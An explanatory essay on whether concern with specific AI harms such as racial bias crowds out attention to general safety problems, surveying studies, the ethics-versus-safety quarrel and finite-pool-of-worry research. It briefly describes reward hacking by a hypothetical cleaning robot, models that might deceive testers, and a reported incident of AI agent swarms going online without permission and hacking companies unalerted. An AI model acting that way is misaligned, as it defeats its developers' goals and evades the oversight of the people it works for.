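# Whether concern with specific AI harms crowds out attention to general safety problems

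## What are specific AI harms and general safety problems, and why are they treated as rivals?

People who work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about where to start. Some study harms that AI systems already cause, such as when a hiring tool ranks Black applicants lower. Others study weaknesses in how engineers build and understand AI systems, because one such weakness could lead to many different harms, including some far worse than any to date. Since about 2016, people on each side have complained that the other side takes up attention, money and political goodwill. Some say that concern with particular harms, especially racial bias, leaves too little for work on the general problems. The opposite complaint, that talk of extreme risk draws attention away from harm already happening, is at least as familiar.

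### A specific harm: face analysis that fails on darker-skinned women

A specific harm is an identifiable injury from an AI system in use. Many specific harms are cases of algorithmic bias, in which an automated system treats one group systematically worse than others. For example, a lender's software might give women lower credit limits than equally qualified men.

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) measured a bias of this kind in three commercial products that classify faces in photographs as male or female. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard collection of test photographs and 86.2% of another, so the researchers gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament, and their populations are near opposite ends of the range of human skin colour.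 A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step medical classification, and the researchers counted the first three steps as lighter and the last three as darker. In the spring of 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table shows each product's error rate for each group.

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
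|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A customer who looked only at overall accuracy, which ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, would have missed these differences. They also appeared within the South African portraits alone, where image quality was consistent, so they were not simply a result of the European portraits tending to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru were cautious about the cause. Darker skin may go together with face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the companies' training data, and the companies' documentation did not describe those data.

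A wrong label on a politician's portrait is harmless by itself, but people can be hurt when somebody acts on output like this. The researchers worried mainly that police who rely on related face-recognition software would accuse the wrong person.

### A general problem: a robot that games its reward

A general safety problem is a weakness in how people build or understand AI systems, and it can lead to many different harms. The leading example is misalignment, which is the failure to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend.

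*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sets out five research problems about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Its running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot trained by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a numerical reward.

Suppose the designers want a clean office. They cannot write that goal directly into code, so they reward the robot whenever its camera detects no mess. Mopping up a spill earns the reward, but so does switching off the camera or throwing a sheet over the spill, which leaves the mess in place. Training favours whichever method is easiest. Behaviour that satisfies the reward formula but defeats its purpose is called reward hacking. More training data would not help, because the fault lies in the formula, and a more capable robot can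 find more ways to exploit it.

Another of the five problems, avoiding side effects, shows what "general" means. A robot rewarded only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase in its path. Its designers can add a specific fix, such as a penalty for broken vases, but they would also have to account for electrical sockets and walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can list every possible disruption. They would rather find a general method for limiting side effects of any kind, which a painting robot and a factory controller could share.

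Opacity is also a general problem. The developers of a modern AI model can read every number inside it and still not know why it gave a particular answer. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain that many researchers think this necessary because watching what a system does is not enough if it might deceive its testers, or if whether it discriminates depends on how it reaches its decisions. If a hiring model turns down many Black applicants, for example, its decisions alone may not reveal whether it has worked out race from names and postcodes, but its intermediate calculations might. The same technique would help both a civil-rights investigator and a researcher who fears deception, which makes it odd to treat their concerns as rivals.

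### How two communities formed

The quarrel took much of its present shape in 2016. That May, ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of Northpointe software that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among people who did not reoffend, the software had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among people who did, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk. Race was not among the 137 questions behind the scores. Northpointe disputed the analysis and did not publish its formula. The argument soon centered on the mathematics of fairness.

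The reporters also found people whom the scores had clearly affected. In Wisconsin, Judge James Babler saw that Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower, had a high score. Babler rejected a plea deal for a year in county jail and sentenced Zilly to two years in state prison. On appeal, he cut the term to eighteen months, saying he would probably have given that sentence without the score.

Within weeks Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, used ProPublica's findings as part of an argument about priorities in the New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had been warning about machines smarter than humans. Crawford observed that these warnings had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, and called them "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today." Crawford also objected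 to who had set the agenda, pointing out that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, who perhaps had little else to fear from AI. In October, eight days after the White House published a report on the future of AI, Crawford and Calo (2016) argued in *Nature*, in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use.

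Both articles describe concern with general safety problems crowding out attention to specific harms. That description doesn't fit *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* very well, although the paper appeared in the same month as Crawford's newspaper article. Amodei and colleagues wrote that they strongly supported work on fairness and privacy, and that people can discuss accidents productively without scenarios about superintelligence. Their technical agenda didn't require them to oppose research on bias.

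But the two groups did have different origins. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces the AI ethics community to critical theory, the social study of science and research on algorithmic fairness. The AI safety community has older roots in the problem of controlling machines, and many of its current members joined to reduce existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In many cases the two sides had hardly talked to each other. A few months before he went to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms. Häggström (2024) recounts how Aaronson then discovered that the two communities "despise each other".

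Kelsey Piper described the split that August in Vox's *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*. Piper reported that people in AI ethics thought alignment researchers were neglecting real problems in favour of future ones that might never arrive. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and himself close to the safety camp, conceded that some people working on long-term policy did ignore or minimise immediate harms. Many alignment researchers regarded much of the ethics work at leading companies as glorified public relations that did not change the course of AI development.

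The ethics side complained about diverted effort, while the alignment side, in Piper's telling, mostly complained about futile effort, which need not take anything from anyone else. Piper attributed the hostility to a sense of competition. When attention and resources feel scarce, people see other projects as coming at the expense of their own. Piper offered this as an instinct, without measurements. The article's comparison with climate science suggests that the two kinds of work need not be rivals, since researchers who study today's heat waves and researchers who model the worst case for the next century seldom denounce each other.

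The split became front-page news in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. According to Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023), Musk signed but the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. Several people who had spent years criticising the AI industry attacked the March letter, even though it called for a pause. According to Bristow and colleagues, they objected that it gave speculative risks disproportionate attention and disregarded harms the industry was already causing.

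### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

Journalists and researchers often separate the two sets of concerns by date, calling bias a near-term problem and misalignment a long-term one. These labels are insulting, since "near-term" suggests short-sightedness and "long-term" suggests wisdom. They also conflate several distinctions. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that a single writer might define near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the technology has to be.

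This confusion has led people to misunderstand each other's arguments. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded to Bostrom's case for taking superintelligence seriously with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. But Bostrom's argument did not depend on its arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two men disagreed about whether work on the danger was important and feasible at the time.

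Prunkl and Whittlestone replace the single line with four dimensions, each a matter of degree:

- Capabilities: how advanced the AI systems in question are.
- Impacts: how far into the future the effects reach.
- Certainty: how well anyone understands the problem.
- Extremity: how large the stakes are.

Bias can arise at any level of capability, from a scored questionnaire to an advanced AI system. Misalignment is now a present problem too, though in 2020 a reasonable person could have thought it would arise only in much more advanced machines. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that, over the preceding two months, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents in which their AI agents went onto the internet without permission. Swarms of OpenAI's agents had jointly hacked the software platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI itself, without alerting any human.

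Both problems can do harm now and might do lasting harm later, so their impacts do not separate them cleanly either. Today, a biased score can lengthen a prison sentence and a misaligned agent can break into a computer. Prunkl and Whittlestone also ask whether injustices that algorithms now perpetuate could leave irreversible inequalities. The permanent loss of human control that alignment researchers fear most would come later, if at all.

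Specific harms and general safety problems differ mainly in how certain and how extreme they are. Researchers have measured bias in products on sale, even if they dispute what a fair product would look like. Small forms of misalignment are also well documented, but the case that it could cause extinction rests on extrapolation. Extinction, however, is about as extreme as an outcome can be, whereas a biased tool usually harms people one at a time, though the total harm may be very large. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this tension between certainty and extremity drives much of the divide. Someone who prefers well-understood problems and someone who prefers to work on whatever could go most badly wrong will choose different projects even if they agree on every fact. Moral views add to the divide, since a person who puts the worst-off first has a reason to work on discrimination whatever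 the odds of catastrophe.

### The objection that two camps are a caricature

Bristow and colleagues describe the stereotypes of the two camps mainly to challenge them. They point out that both sides doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously, and that both support many of the same policies. People's views on open-source models, corporate power and how fast AI will improve do not all follow from their answer to a single question, and many people hold combinations of views that fit neither camp. Dividing people into two camps can also become self-fulfilling if newcomers learn that they have to pick a side.

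Bristow and colleagues are right about individuals, but the boundary of AI safety as a field still affects who collaborates with whom and whom governments count as experts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that most definitions of AI safety would include research on bias, yet people in the field often treat that research as marginal. Bristow and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement about how likely people are to build AI agents they cannot control may lie near the root of the other disagreements. They also withheld some of their references to protect individuals, which suggests that the hostility exists outside the press too.

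The debate has more than two factions. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier on Security, September 2023) identified three. The guide from Texas Public Radio three years later also covers accelerationists, who want faster development and little regulation, and a populist right worried about jobs, child safety and the power of technology companies. Another group holds that AI is a "normal technology", powerful but comparable to earlier ones.

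That last group fits neither stereotype. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, written by AI as Normal Technology's leading writers in autumn 2026, accepts that governments invest far too little in protecting against catastrophes that AI could make worse, but rejects the argument that AI itself threatens human survival. It makes its own complaint about distraction, saying that news of hacks by swarms of AI agents drew a smattering of headlines, while the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, with its warnings of extinction, drew vastly more. The two-camp picture would have placed the neglected concern in this example, large-scale cyberattacks by AI agents, on the safety side.

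## Who claims that one concern displaces the other, and what would show it?

People who say that concern with specific AI harms holds back work on general safety problems may mean different things. Some mean that it takes attention and money away from that work. Others mean that it blurs the meaning of "safety", makes the cause partisan, or encourages patches that leave the underlying fault in place. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. Only the first is crowding out in the strict sense, in which more attention or resources for one concern cause another to receive less than it otherwise would have.

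### Four complaints about specific harms

The best-known person to complain about lost attention is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early alignment researcher who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers write, quotes him as complaining that "modern small issues that obviously wouldn't kill everyone" had "derailed AGI notkilleveryoneism". AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, and "notkilleveryoneism" is a deliberately clumsy name for the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. The commenter gives only these two fragments, so it is hard to tell which issues Yudkowsky had in mind.

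The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on AGI ethics* reproduces Yudkowsky's reply to a computer scientist at Cornell. The computer scientist had written on social media that AI researchers were starting to think about bad outcomes, and mentioned a seminar on ethical challenges and a talk by a labour economist. Yudkowsky replied that he expected "ethical" discussion to do more harm than good, as "a cheap, easy, attention-grabbing distraction from technical issues". He added that the ethics of bridge-building is that your bridge should not fall down and kill people, and that the hard part is knowing how to keep it up. He probably meant the ethics of AGI, not of the narrower systems that score defendants or job applicants. One reader of the post made this point in objecting to another, who seems to have taken the statement as an attack on research into bias. The quotation is therefore weaker evidence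 of hostility to bias research than it first appears.

Another LessWrong commenter says that people who think the "real problem" with AI is a short-term one will look for clever fixes, and may "syphon funding/talent away" from alignment research. The commenter also argues that halting the development of dangerous AI would prevent or delay many lesser harms, while fixing a lesser harm does nothing about extinction. The commenter describes how the diversion could happen but gives no figures. Evidence for it would be researchers or grants that moved from general problems to specific ones, or that would have gone to general problems if the specific ones had been less prominent.

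Some people complain that the word "safety" now covers too much. A chatbot may cite safety both when it refuses to write an erotic story and when it refuses to explain how to make a plague. Some people in the field say that engineers who watch their employers fuss over trivial misuse stop taking safety seriously. Others reply that the staff who police chatbots' output are mostly not the staff who work on catastrophic risk. The word's meaning has also drifted for other reasons. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* quotes a researcher who claimed to do "alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and suggests that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI Policy* that the media also use one label, "AI legislation", for bills on deepfakes, biased decision-making and rogue AI. A vague word does no damage by itself, but it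 would do damage if managers spent money set aside for general safety problems on something else called safety, or if annoyance with one kind of safety turned people against the other.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks something like this has happened in American politics. He argues that the ethics side's concerns are "poisoning the well" for existential risk. He says the Trump administration and many in Congress came to loathe the word "safety", although they will discuss extinction once someone has had a chance to explain it. He is describing a loss of goodwill rather than attention, since general problems could get more news coverage than ever and still have less support in one party. To test this, a researcher would need to find out whether support for the same safety measure falls among one party's voters or legislators when someone ties it to bias.

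The complaint about patches concerns the quality of the work. The commenter who worries about lost talent also fears that people preoccupied with one harm will let companies build anything "as long as it doesn't demonstrate this particular failure mode". Penalizing a robot for breaking vases would be such a patch. The complaint holds only if the underlying fault survives the patch and the people in charge become less careful because of the patch.

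### The opposite complaint

The claim that talk of extreme risk displaces concern with present harms has had more prominent advocates. In June 2023, days after the one-sentence statement on extinction, The Atlantic published an article called *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy*. The mathematician Häggström quotes the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker's description, in that article, of existential risk as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Later that month *Nature* published an editorial called *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. In her book *Unmasking AI*, published that year, Joy Buolamwini, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, also criticised the focus on existential risk.

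*Nature*'s editors argued that doomsday stories drive nations to race each other in AI and let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk and regulation, according to the summary in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). If they are right, people who suffer from biased systems lose a say in what governments do, even if newspapers go on reporting their cases.

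The complaint became common again in the autumn of 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic put human extinction in the headlines. Ball (2026) argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. Branko Marcetic wrote in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) that nobody needs to wait for a catastrophe to see the havoc. Interviewed for *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026), Wharton business school professor Ethan Mollick worried that existential risk was "stealing all the attention" from jobs and much else.

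Other critics that autumn were more concerned with who benefits. Grossman (2026) wrote in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* that we already have proven ways to deal with disruptive technology, and that anyone who opposes using them may find apocalyptic fantasies "a useful distraction". Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warned in the British magazine Prospect that governments building regulations around a "future fantasy" will give up on the hard work of governing the technology they have. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* argues that speculation about out-of-control AI helps people avoid thinking about AI that obeys orders, such as the software the Israeli army used to draw up lists of targets in Gaza.

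These articles no longer centre on racial bias, and their examples are mostly war, jobs and health care. Several of the critics also partly accept the concern about existential risk. Mollick said that of course people should worry about the apocalypse, and Grossman that existential risk "deserves some attention". The Nation's writer, who thinks the researchers' fears can't be completely dismissed, wants governments to nationalise AI companies and set up an international nonproliferation system. An alignment researcher could agree with much of that. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* hardly treats the concerns as rivals. It argues that the technology threatens many kinds of catastrophe, whether or not it causes extinction, and that private companies should not have such power over it.

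The campaign group AlgorithmWatch makes the displacement claim in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), citing $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy has directed to safety research focused on alignment. The group argues that people who treat superintelligence as destiny place it above democratic governance, the limits of the planet and corporate accountability. But the funding is evidence of a loss to work on specific harms only if some of that money would otherwise have gone there.

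The philosopher Huw Price answered *Nature*'s editors directly in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). He argues that a risk manager can ignore a possible disaster only if it is improbable enough, and that the worse the disaster, the more improbable it has to be. Airlines have roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price offers that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could end the species. The editors would have needed great confidence to dismiss the danger, and Price doubts that they had the expertise to justify it. A standard objection is that this reasoning would let anybody block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. Price replies that experts' probabilities for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

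This is a good argument against ignoring existential risk, but it doesn't settle whether attention to it takes time or money away from other concerns. Price accepts that both are limited. He concludes that one community should handle both kinds of risk, so that neither side wastes effort by specialising too narrowly.

### Who asks whom to be quiet

When Häggström began planning his essay on the quarrel, he expected to find each side accusing the other of taking attention away from it. He concluded instead that calls for the other side to withdraw from public attention come "overwhelmingly" from AI ethics. On the safety side he found little more than an occasional snide remark from Yudkowsky and comparisons like one by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer. Hinton told Rolling Stone in 2023 that the possibility of digital intelligence replacing humans was a more serious threat than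 bias and discrimination, but added that these were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently".

Häggström accuses Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two prominent critics of the safety community, of quoting Hinton's remark without its last fourteen words. Without those words, Hinton appears to dismiss discrimination.

Häggström says openly that he sympathizes with the safety side, and he relied on his reading of the literature rather than a count of statements in a systematic sample. The ethics side's complaints have appeared in *Nature* and *The Atlantic*, while the complaints about specific harms described above come largely from forum threads and social media, where an outsider could easily miss them. Still, the asymmetry he describes is plausible, and his essay suggests a reason for it. People who think existential risk is imaginary lose nothing by asking others to stop discussing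 it. Most alignment researchers think bias is real, so they would have to argue that a real problem deserves less attention, which would sound worse in public.

None of this establishes which concern displaces the other, because the presence or absence of complaints doesn't prove whether a field has lost money.

### The distraction argument, forwards and backwards

The distraction argument holds that people should play down one concern because it draws attention from a more important one. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the version aimed at existential risk in two premises. Its factual premise is that talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:

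- Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
- Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy, while arguing for self-regulation.
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on future AI.

The linking premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms of AI today.

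For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anybody. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT excited investors and alarmed people about existential risk at the same time. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but executives in tobacco and energy also dominated debates about their industries, usually by playing down the dangers.

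They doubt the effects on companies and politicians to begin with. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills about deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk.

Swoboda and colleagues object to the linking premise on the grounds that attention and resources are not always zero-sum. They grant that some trade-offs are real. For instance, someone worried about bias may prioritize cleaning a system's training data, but on some accounts of existential risk that work would be ineffective. Overall, they judge the distraction claim "largely unsupported".

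Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so this analysis also comes partly from the safety side. Its logic is sound, but some of its evidence is thin. One governor's signatures and one company's embarrassment show that present harms still get attention, but they don't show that those harms get as much attention as they would have if nobody had mentioned extinction.

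One can also make the reverse argument, that talk of specific harms distracts from general safety problems. Its factual premise is easier to defend, because the counterexamples to the original argument are examples of the reversed one. Google responded to a scandal about biased output. Newsom signed bills on present harms and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk, complaining that its focus on the largest models overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised ones.

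Again, it is unclear whether concern with other harms was a reason for the veto or only a respectable way to explain it, because Newsom also said that the bill could burden California's AI companies and hinder innovation. According to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, the bill's author suspected bad faith when members of Congress lobbied against the bill, and called their argument "whataboutism".

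The claim that concern with specific AI harms distracts from general safety assumes a fixed pool of attention, as does the more familiar claim that existential risk distracts from specific harms. Anyone who rejects the familiar claim because attention can grow should be equally wary of this one. But one reply that Swoboda and colleagues give to the familiar claim doesn't work against the reversed one. They suggest that existential risk draws attention to other risks because so many different paths could lead to it. A biased hiring tool is a much narrower topic, and a person can learn all about it without ever thinking of misalignment.

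Readers of *Yudkowsky on AGI ethics* disagreed about how discussing near-term ethics affects attention to existential risk. One thought it might make academics more willing to talk about technical safety. Another had seen people dismiss existential risk and then propose work on a narrower ethical issue, apparently as a conciliatory gesture, though that work would do nothing about the risk. Several studies have looked for evidence that talk of extinction leaves concern about bias intact, but such evidence would not by itself show that talk of bias leaves concern about extinction intact.

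### Why worries might help each other

Mowshowitz's general view is that people should assume claims of distraction are false unless somebody shows otherwise. Learning that AI is frightening in one way rarely makes people less afraid of it in another, and more often makes them more afraid. In economic terms, worries about AI are usually complements, like printers and ink, rather than substitutes, like tea and coffee.

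He allows for exceptions. An organisation with a fixed budget has to choose between concerns, politicians have limited attention, and a critic who hears five arguments may answer only the weakest. Some short-term fixes also use up effort on methods that will not work for more capable systems. And he believes that the ethics side has politically damaged the cause of preventing extinction, so he evidently doesn't think that people who share a worry always help each other. Concern about one problem can make voters more concerned about the other even when the two causes hurt each other in Congress.

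The blogger Scott Alexander tested the idea with parallel cases in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*. The economist Daron Acemoglu had dismissed long-term AI risk in favour of near-term problems such as unemployment, and some readers defended this by saying that the public has only so much interest in AI. Alexander asked why nobody argues this way about other subjects. He suggested that concern about police brutality doesn't displace concern about police faking evidence, because each makes people readier to believe in the other, and that obstruction in Congress and new COVID variants are too unrelated to compete. Even close matches for the AI case sound odd, such as a demand to forget pandemic preparedness because people are dying of pneumonia now.

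Alexander's cases show that people seldom make the argument, but they don't show that attention never runs short. Health departments have to choose between stockpiling for a pandemic and treating pneumonia, whatever their officials say in public. He does find one real example, in which a writer wanted to spend money on supporting disabled people instead of researching cures. A charity or agency might fund both from a single disability budget, so more money for one would mean less for the other.

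He argues that AI has no such common budget. Long-term AI research gets its money from donors who care about existential risk, and if they stopped funding it, they would probably fund work to prevent nuclear war or pandemics, not work on algorithmic bias. Likewise, a civil-rights foundation that lost interest in biased algorithms would probably not start funding alignment. This reasoning applies less well to a government institute or a company's safety department, where one manager may well divide a single budget between the two concerns.

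### How to measure displacement

Häggström reduces the disagreement to two models. In the first, the total attention available to both fields is fixed, so any attention one field gains is taken from the other. In the second, attention to one field increases the total, and some of the increase may spill over to the other field. With enough spillover, both gain. These models are two ends of a scale, and we can use simple arithmetic to estimate where a real case falls between them.

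Count attention in any convenient unit, such as newspaper articles. Suppose some event raises attention to specific harms by S units, and total attention to AI problems by T units. Attention to general problems must then change by T − S. Dividing the loss to general problems by the gain to specific harms gives the displacement ratio:

displacement ratio = (S − T) / S = 1 − T/S

At a ratio of 1, general problems lose one unit of attention for every unit that specific harms gain. At 0 they lose none, and below 0 they gain attention too.

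Suppose newspapers would have published 60 articles on specific AI harms and 40 on general safety problems, but a scandal over a biased system leads them to publish 20 more on specific harms. If the total stays at 100, the scandal has displaced 20 articles on general problems, but if it rises to 120, it has displaced none.

| New total | Specific | General | Displacement ratio | General share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
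| 100 | 80 | 20 | 1 | 20.0% |
| 115 | 80 | 35 | 0.25 | 30.4% |
| 120 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 33.3% |
| 130 | 80 | 50 | −0.5 | 38.5% |

With a total of 130, general problems get ten more articles than they would have had, yet their share falls from 40% to 38.5%. Their share also falls in the row for 120, where the scandal takes no articles from them. In this example, their share would rise only if the total passed 133. So a falling share of headlines, bills or grants does not prove crowding out, though people on both sides are tempted to treat it as proof. American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 bills on AI in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. When a field grows that fast, a subject can lose much of its share while the number of bills about it rises.

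The ratio is hard to measure because it compares what happened with what would have happened without the extra concern about specific harms, which nobody can observe directly. Last year's figures are a poor substitute because advances in AI raise both concerns at once. A more capable model gives people new biased outputs to report and new reasons to fear losing control of AI.

Ignoring this can reverse the answer. Suppose the same 60 articles on specific harms and 40 on general problems were last year's figures, and a powerful new model would by itself have raised them to 75 and 60 this year. A bias scandal also breaks this year, and newspapers publish 95 and 50. Compared with last year, both subjects gained, and the ratio is about −0.3, which looks like spillover. Compared with what the new model alone would have produced, specific harms gained 20 articles and general problems lost 10, so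 the true ratio is 0.5.

Researchers can avoid the problem in two main ways. They can run an experiment in which they show randomly chosen people news about one kind of risk and compare their worries with everyone else's. Or they can look for an event that raises concern about specific harms when nothing else about AI has changed, which is difficult because companies release new models every few weeks.

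Anyone measuring displacement also has to decide what to count. A study of how a hiring model represents race might count as work on both specific harms and general safety, and a grant for "AI safety" might be for either. Articles, dollars and laws need separate ratios, since a subject can gain press coverage while losing funding. These ratios don't measure goodwill or the quality of technical fixes, so the complaints about partisanship and patches need different evidence.

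## Does worry about one AI risk reduce the public's worry about another?

Some psychologists think people have a limited capacity for worry, so becoming more anxious about one danger makes them less anxious about others. They call this the finite pool of worry. If it exists and applies to AI, news stories about racist algorithms would make readers slightly less afraid of losing control of AI, and warnings of extinction would slightly reduce their concern about racist algorithms.

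The psychologist Elke Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, traced the idea that worry about one risk reduces worry about another to a 1991 paper by Linville and Fischer. She cautioned people who wanted to make the public more frightened of global warming that, if they succeeded, the public might care less about something else that mattered.

Weber's main evidence came from farmers in Argentina, who worked through two versions of a farm-planning exercise. In each, they rated from 0 to 10 how much they worried about national politics, the weather and climate, the cost of supplies and the price of their crops. One version included a seasonal forecast of La Niña, a climate pattern that meant poor conditions. With the forecast, the farmers worried more about climate and less about politics, although the political risk was the same. In both versions,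 farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about climate (correlations of about −0.5).

Weber also described a "single action bias," in which worried people tend to take one protective step and then stop, apparently because the step relieves the worry. For example, farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate or buy crop insurance. If governments behave this way, banning one harmful use of AI could make lawmakers feel that they had dealt with AI. That would fit the complaint about patches better than the complaint about attention.

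### Worry and attention during the pandemic

COVID-19 was a much larger test because it gave almost everyone a new and urgent worry within a few weeks. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 2,777 UK residents about climate change in April 2019, then asked 1,858 of them the same questions in June 2020, about three months into lockdown.

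Concern about climate change had hardly moved. Three of four measures of how serious people thought it was showed no significant change, and the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents had become very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

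People did talk about the climate much less during the pandemic. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145% of UK tweets in the year before the pandemic, but in only 0.064% between March and August 2020. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, found that US Facebook users shared 80% less climate content as the virus spread in spring 2020. Sharing recovered briefly in the autumn, during record wildfires and droughts.

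*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found that as people in the United States, Italy and China became more concerned about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. An earlier conference poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), drew on about 20,000 survey responses and reported that people whose worry about the virus grew also worried more about the climate. Tweets and news about unemployment and the economy also increased along with those about the virus, presumably because the pandemic was putting people out of work. A scandal over a biased algorithm might likewise draw attention to alignment, rather than away from it, if people see the two as connected.

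Other evidence suggests that worry about one risk may temporarily reduce worry about another. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* links higher numbers of COVID-19 cases and deaths to fewer tweets about climate change, and presents this as support for a finite pool of worry, but tweet counts measure attention rather than worry. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) provides stronger evidence because it measures emotion. Tweets about climate change expressed less fear and anxiety during surges of COVID-19, even after the analysis controlled for news coverage, natural disasters and political events. The effect was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. However, people who tweet about climate change are hardly typical of the public.

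The British survey also had no comparison group unaffected by the pandemic. School strikes and Australian wildfires happened between its two rounds and could have raised concern by about as much as the virus lowered it. Evensen and colleagues think this unlikely, since the virus was much closer to most people's lives. They suggest instead that climate change has become a permanent part of many people's pool of worry. Earlier research found that concern about climate change fell after the 2008 recession, when the subject was less familiar. Fear of losing control of AI is newer still for most people, so it may be easier to displace than worry about the climate was in 2020.

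The philosophers Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, apply the finite pool of worry to AI, but their concern is that worry about superintelligence reduces worry about climate change. They argue that Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, gives superintelligence a charisma that climate change lacks. They don't measure whether anyone worries less about the climate as a result. In the passage they quote from Weber's later work, she calls attention "small and very finite", but the pandemic studies give good reason not to assume that worry is finite in the same way.

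### Crowding out can run one way only

Most research on AI tests whether talk of extinction reduces concern about present harms. Sotis (2023), in *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern*, gives a reason to doubt that the results carry over to the opposite direction. Sotis studied polls from 31 European countries between 2012 and 2019 using a Lotka–Volterra model, which biologists use to describe species that eat, compete with or help one another. In its general form for two species, or two worries x and y, the growth rate of each depends on the size of both:

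growth rate of x = a + bx + cy

growth rate of y = d + ey + fx

If c is negative, more of worry y reduces worry x, and if f is positive, more of worry x increases worry y. The equations allow c and f to have opposite signs, so worry about one risk can increase worry about another, which then reduces worry about the first.

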